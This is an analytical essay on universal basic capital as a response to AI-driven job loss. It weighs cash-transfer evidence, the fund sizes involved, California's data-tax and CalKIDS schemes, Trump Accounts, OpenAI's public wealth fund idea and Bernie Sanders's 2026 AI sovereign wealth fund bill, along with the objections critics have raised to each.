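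A trial by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund, provides good evidence on how cash affects work. For three years from late 2020, 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. The researchers assigned people at random, so any later difference between the groups was probably due to the money.

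Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week and employment by about two percentage points. Not counting the payments, recipients earned roughly $1,500 a year less than the comparison group. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find noticeably better jobs, though some younger recipients may have pursued more education. In a companion paper on health, the team found that stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these effects had faded by the second.

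Most recipients worked nearly as much as before, so these results do not support the fear that people would stop working if they had a basic income. They are also disappointing for anyone who hoped that cash would help people into better careers. They give little reason to prefer ownership to a basic income, because an extra $12,000 a year in dividends would probably affect people's work in much the same way. The recipients also knew that the money would stop after three years, and they could still find jobs, so the trial cannot show how people would cope if machines had taken most of the work.

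### How much capital it would take

A fund that pays out 4% of its value each year would need $300,000 for every person to match the OpenResearch payment of $12,000 a year.

A stake in one very successful company would give each person little money. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.75 trillion. A 2% stake would be worth $35 billion, or about $100 for each US resident if the government sold it and divided the proceeds. If a fund instead kept the stake and paid out 4% a year, each person would receive about $4 annually. The fund would have to sell shares to pay that unless the company paid a dividend.

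Giving every US resident $300,000 of capital would take about $100 trillion, the value of nearly sixty companies worth $1.7 trillion each. A national fund would therefore need to own a large part of the economy's capital, and a few stakes in AI companies would not be enough. Norway's fund has reached this scale per person, with about $320,000 for each inhabitant, but Norway has fewer than six million people and has had decades of oil revenue.

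The payments would also be risky. If the shares in this example fell by 15% and then rose by 45% from that low, the 2% stake would go from $35 billion to less than $30 billion and then to about $43 billion. A fund that owned many companies would swing less, but it could still lose a lot in a general crash. If $300,000 of capital lost 15%, a 4% payout would drop from $12,000 to $10,200. A government could smooth the payments by holding back money in good years, or it could use taxes to guarantee a minimum, which would again add a basic income to the plan.

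Building up the capital gradually would take decades. If the government put $1,000 a year into an account for each person and the investments earned 5% after inflation, each account would reach $300,000 after about 57 years, provided nobody withdrew anything before then. The deposits would cost about $340 billion a year in total.

Freeman, like Huang and Manning, replies that slow growth is a reason to begin now, while workers still have bargaining power. Faster AI progress might also make the shares grow much more quickly than 5% a year. The public would benefit most from that growth if it received the shares free. A fund that buys shares pays a price that already reflects the profits investors expect, so it earns an unusually high return only if AI proves more profitable than they expected.

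A tax could begin sharing out the profits within a year or two of becoming law, whereas a new fund would have little to distribute for decades. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that AI would have to be about five or six times as productive as existing automation for its profits to fund a basic income worth 11% of GDP, even if no new jobs appeared. Dario Amodei has suggested a tax-funded basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He would fund it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, as Hogg (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*.

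## Attempts to give citizens a share, from California to Congress

Two programmes that resemble universal basic capital, California's CalKIDS accounts and the federal Trump Accounts, are already law. Both invest a small sum for a child, who has to wait years to use it. Larger schemes, which would give adults a share of technology companies' revenue or stock, are still proposals.

### California's data tax and wealth fund

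Newsom proposed his data dividend in 2019, soon after he became governor, but did not explain how it would work. According to Berggruen and Gardels, he asked the Berggruen Institute to help with the details. The institute hired Blue Sky Consulting Group, headed by Tim Gage, a former state finance director.

The consultants designed a tax on revenue that depends on users' data. It would cover platforms where users deal with one another, such as eBay and Uber, as well as targeted advertising and sales of personal data. Only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue would pay. A 1% tax on their Californian revenue from these activities would have raised $434 million a year, based on 2021 figures. The money would go into a state wealth fund in which every adult had an account.

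California has about 31 million adults, so each would have received about $14 a year. A 10% rate would have brought in about $140 each, but few companies could easily give up a tenth of their revenue, as opposed to their profits. California never enacted the tax. Berggruen and Gardels argue that it would raise much more today, because California's technology companies have grown and a new version could cover AI models that learn from people's data. They concede that companies might leave if California acted alone. That risk depends on the wording of the law, because a company could not escape a tax on sales to Californians just by moving its offices.

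State Senate majority leader Bob Hertzberg, Eric Schmidt and Snap co-founder Evan Spiegel, all associates of the Berggruen Institute, later proposed in the *Los Angeles Times* that California start a wealth fund with the large budget surplus the pandemic had left. According to the institute, Californians over 18 would own shares in a broad pool of investments, including start-ups. Companies could contribute stock in return for a tax benefit like the one that donors to non-profit universities receive.

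This plan is the closest of the Californian schemes to the book, because it would have given every adult a stake in the wider economy. But it relied on a budget surplus, which is an unreliable source of money, and by 2023 California was facing a deficit. If the state had put in $10 billion, each adult would have owned about $320 of investments. The plan did not become law.

### CalKIDS and the 2026 executive order

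California does run CalKIDS, which deposits up to $1,500 for each low-income first grader in a public school and invests the money until the child needs it for college or other training after high school. A full $1,500 deposit growing by 5% a year would be worth about $2,700 after twelve years. That would help with tuition, but a student who spends it at 18 has no capital left when they start work. CalKIDS therefore belongs more to the skills half of predistribution than to the assets half.

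The state links these accounts to ScholarShare, a college savings plan with tax-free investment returns. ScholarShare held $17.7 billion in 467,000 accounts in June 2025, or about $38,000 per account. The tax exemption is worth far more to families with that much to invest than to a child with only the state's deposit.

On 21 May 2026, California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), on AI and work. His press release, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), lists "universal basic capital concepts" among the policies the state would explore. The order itself does not contain that phrase.

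In the order, Newsom told his business office to support employee-owned companies and look for regulations that hold them back. He gave the state's labour agency until 17 November to review what displaced workers receive, including severance in company stock. Both measures could spread ownership, but only to people who work, or recently worked, at a company that offers it. Another agency had until 15 October to suggest ways to improve the incentives for AI development, possibly by redirecting part of AI companies' revenue. That money would go to socially useful AI projects that the market neglects, not to citizens.

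The order "does not have the force of law", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts*. It mostly calls for studies and recommendations from state agencies. Its first product was a public dashboard that tracks unemployment claims in occupations exposed to AI. The Governor of California's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026) reported no statewide rise in claims from these occupations in June, although claims had risen among exposed workers with college degrees and in the San Francisco Bay Area.

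The agencies must also consider the results of an online consultation. More than 2,700 people took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. The consultation is closer to the citizens' assemblies in the book's second chapter than to its economic proposal, although participants volunteered and were not chosen at random.

In September, Newsom signed a law that makes employers disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The law may help the state notice displacement, but it gives displaced workers no capital. In November, Newsom released a report on AI under a separate order on safety. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to turn the safety recommendations into law starting in January, in a statement in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). Becerra did not mention universal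 basic capital there, but a statement about safety would not usually cover it.

### Trump Accounts

Congress created Trump Accounts in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025. The federal government deposits $1,000 for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Berggruen and Gardels overstate who is eligible when they write that every citizen under eight receives the money. A child born in 2020 can have an account but doesn't qualify for the $1,000.

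The money goes into funds that track the American stock market, and the child cannot withdraw it before turning 18. Families may add up to $5,000 a year. At a return of 5%, the government's deposit alone would grow to $2,400 by the time the child turns 18, while a child whose parents always paid in the maximum would have roughly $140,000. The deposit is the same for everyone, but the accounts could widen the gap between rich and poor children because the tax advantages are worth most to families who can save.

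Senator Ted Cruz, who promoted the accounts, argued that people who own no stocks may not feel invested in American free enterprise, and that the accounts would "give everyone a stake". His argument is very close to Berggruen's hope that common ownership would put people in the same boat. Like the book's proposal, the accounts give shares to individuals, but they offer nothing to an adult whose job disappears. The $1,000 comes from the federal budget, so existing shareholders give up no stock.

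Britain tried a similar policy earlier, when Tony Blair's government launched the Child Trust Fund in 2003. The scheme needed new money for every generation, which made it easy to cancel, and David Cameron's government ended it in 2011 to save money. It opened 6.3 million accounts, which were worth £9 billion by April 2023. The government had contributed £2 billion of that, and the rest came from family deposits and investment growth. Berggruen and Gardels call this a clear success, but the average account held only about £1,400, and children born after the scheme closed got nothing.

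Berggruen and Gardels also support a bipartisan effort to open the federal employees' retirement plan to everyone. Participants would choose how much to save, and the government would add 1% of that amount, so someone who saved $2,000 a year would get only $20 from the government.

### Shares in AI companies

In 2026, the debate turned to AI companies' stock. In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay its returns directly to citizens. According to *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026), AI companies would donate shares to the fund voluntarily. Industry sources estimated the donation at 1% to 5% of each company.

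Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had previously supported a basic income and helped pay for the OpenResearch trial. He later suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would receive access to part of a powerful AI system, which they could use, sell or give away. Gardels reports in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* that Altman wants companies above a certain market value to pay a 2.5% tax in stock. Altman had proposed a tax of this kind in 2021, to be paid every year. If the public kept all the shares from that annual tax, it would own half of each company after about 27 years.

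President Trump took up the idea on 5 June 2026, when he told reporters that Americans could become partners in the AI companies. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Altman had first pitched a public stake to Trump in early 2025, and that officials had since discussed voluntary transfers with several executives. One option was to send dividends to every household. Nolan cites a person close to Anthropic who said the company was not discussing a transfer with the administration.

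Investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion in June, so a 1% to 5% stake would be worth only $25 to $125 per US resident. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, told Nolan that the administration would probably need Congress's permission to hold the shares, unless it used a separate government-affiliated body. The talks have not led to a law.

### The Sanders bill

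Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, introduced a far larger scheme, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. According to the bill's summary, every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half its stock. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate their AI business within 90 days, so that the public received shares only in that part. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a list supplied by Congress, would manage the fund and vote its shares.

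Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The fund would distribute 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is slightly over $1,000 per person. Sanders also wants the fund to support health care, education and housing, but these payments would use up the whole distribution. Until the fund grew, it could support those services only by paying each person less.

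The source of the cash is also unclear. Fortune (2026) describes it as a 5% dividend from the AI companies, but many of them reinvest their profits or make losses. If they paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares every year. Its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years, and the public would lose much of the voting power that Sanders wants it to have.

Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. This is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. Payments to the public would still fall with the shares' value.

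Critics quoted by The Center Square warned that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill would continue to tax a company that moves offshore if it is still managed from the United States or keeps mostly the same shareholders, but it would not stop a founder from starting a new company in another country. Many owners would also try to stay below the bill's threshold of $200 million in AI sales, because they would keep the whole company at $199 million but lose half of it at $200 million. The company would then have to double in value for them to recover what they had lost.

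In June, Roll Call (2026) judged that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, but Trump can still veto legislation. Unfinished bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his.

Like the book's proposal, the bill emphasizes ownership, and Gardels counts it as predistribution. But citizens would receive a government payment that looks much like a basic income, rather than accounts or shares of their own. Gardels objects to this and wants individuals and families to own the assets directly. Cruz has a similar view and suggests that people hold index or mutual funds.

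Berggruen had been less strict in 2020. In the Berggruen Institute's *Sharing the Wealth as We Recover Health*, he proposed that the government take shares in companies taxpayers rescued during the pandemic, pool them in a sovereign wealth fund and pay dividends to all citizens. He called this universal basic capital, although Sanders later chose essentially the same structure. The main difference is that taxpayers would have earned the shares by bailing the companies out.

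### Objections to public stakes

In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders agree with the senator that AI is concentrating wealth and power. But they think a government that owns AI companies will be reluctant to regulate them. If the public fund gains whenever the chip maker Nvidia does, the fund's managers will want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible. The government might then weaken rules on safety and labour, or protect the companies from competitors.

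Schneier and Nathan Sanders use Norway as their main example, saying that its dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change. The example is weaker than it looks, because Norway's wealth fund invests only abroad and the state earns its oil money at home partly from direct ownership and partly from its 78% tax. Taxation can therefore create the same dependence. Schneier and Sanders would prefer to tax the energy that data centres use, but a government relying on that revenue would also have a reason to want more data centres.

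Personal accounts would not remove the problem either. If every voter owned AI shares, politicians would hear from millions of people who lose money when a new rule reduces AI companies' profits. The feeling of being in the same boat, which Berggruen values, could make the public less willing to restrain the companies. Investing the accounts in the whole stock market would help, because each person would then gain much less from favours to AI companies.

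Schneier and Nathan Sanders recommend that governments build public AI models as a way to influence the technology itself. They point to Apertus, which Swiss public institutions developed. They admit that it can't match the best commercial models, but value its transparency and compliance with European rules. Public models could pressure companies to behave better, but would not give anyone a share of the companies' wealth.

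Voluntary donations raise a different worry, because a company may expect something in return. Nolan observes that giving away a small stake before going public would cost OpenAI relatively little and win it considerable political goodwill. Suppose it gave the government 2% of its shares, worth $17 billion. If the goodwill spared it a regulation and raised its value by slightly more than 2%, its other shareholders would recover the whole cost. The simplest remedy is a law that sets one compulsory rate for every company, leaving nothing to negotiate. Both Altman's and Sanders's proposed taxes would do this.

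David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes public stakes because he fears that the government would control the companies, whereas Schneier and Nathan Sanders mainly fear that companies would influence the government. Sacks argued that officials could use a state-owned AI to censor information, rewrite history and deny benefits to people with the wrong opinions. He added sarcastically that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax", since the companies' executives had frightened the public with predictions of mass unemployment.

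This is a serious objection to the Sanders bill, which would give presidential nominees half the votes in every large AI company. Members of one party could hold four of the commission's seven seats, a majority. The objection is much weaker against a fund with non-voting shares, or against personal accounts that hold index funds. But non-voting shares would not reduce the financial motive to weaken regulation, and the public would lose the power to block harmful decisions, a power Sanders wants as much as the money.

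### How much influence the book has had

The clearest evidence of influence comes from California. Newsom asked the institute for help, his press release used Gardels and Berggruen's term, and at a forum in 2026 he urged Democrats to pursue universal basic capital. Hertzberg also used the term when he was one of the most powerful people in the legislature. But he and his co-authors were already close to the institute, so their article doesn't show that the institute had persuaded anyone new. Newsom had proposed the data dividend before the book came out, and Gardels and Berggruen borrowed the idea from him. The effect on California's laws seems small so far.

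There is little sign that the book shaped the federal schemes. Britain had opened investment accounts for children long before Congress did, and Alaska has paid dividends from a public fund since the 1980s. In the summary of his bill, Sanders cites Alaska's fund and recent proposals by OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Gardels, Berggruen or their book.

The term has also spread further. In October 2026, MATR's *Elon Musk Giving Out SpaceX Shares* (2026), a business-news item from Montana, described Musk's giveaway as a step towards universal basic capital and said the idea was gaining support in both parties. The giveaway is a private gift of shares in one company rather than a fund for every citizen, which suggests that people now use the term for almost any plan that hands out stock.
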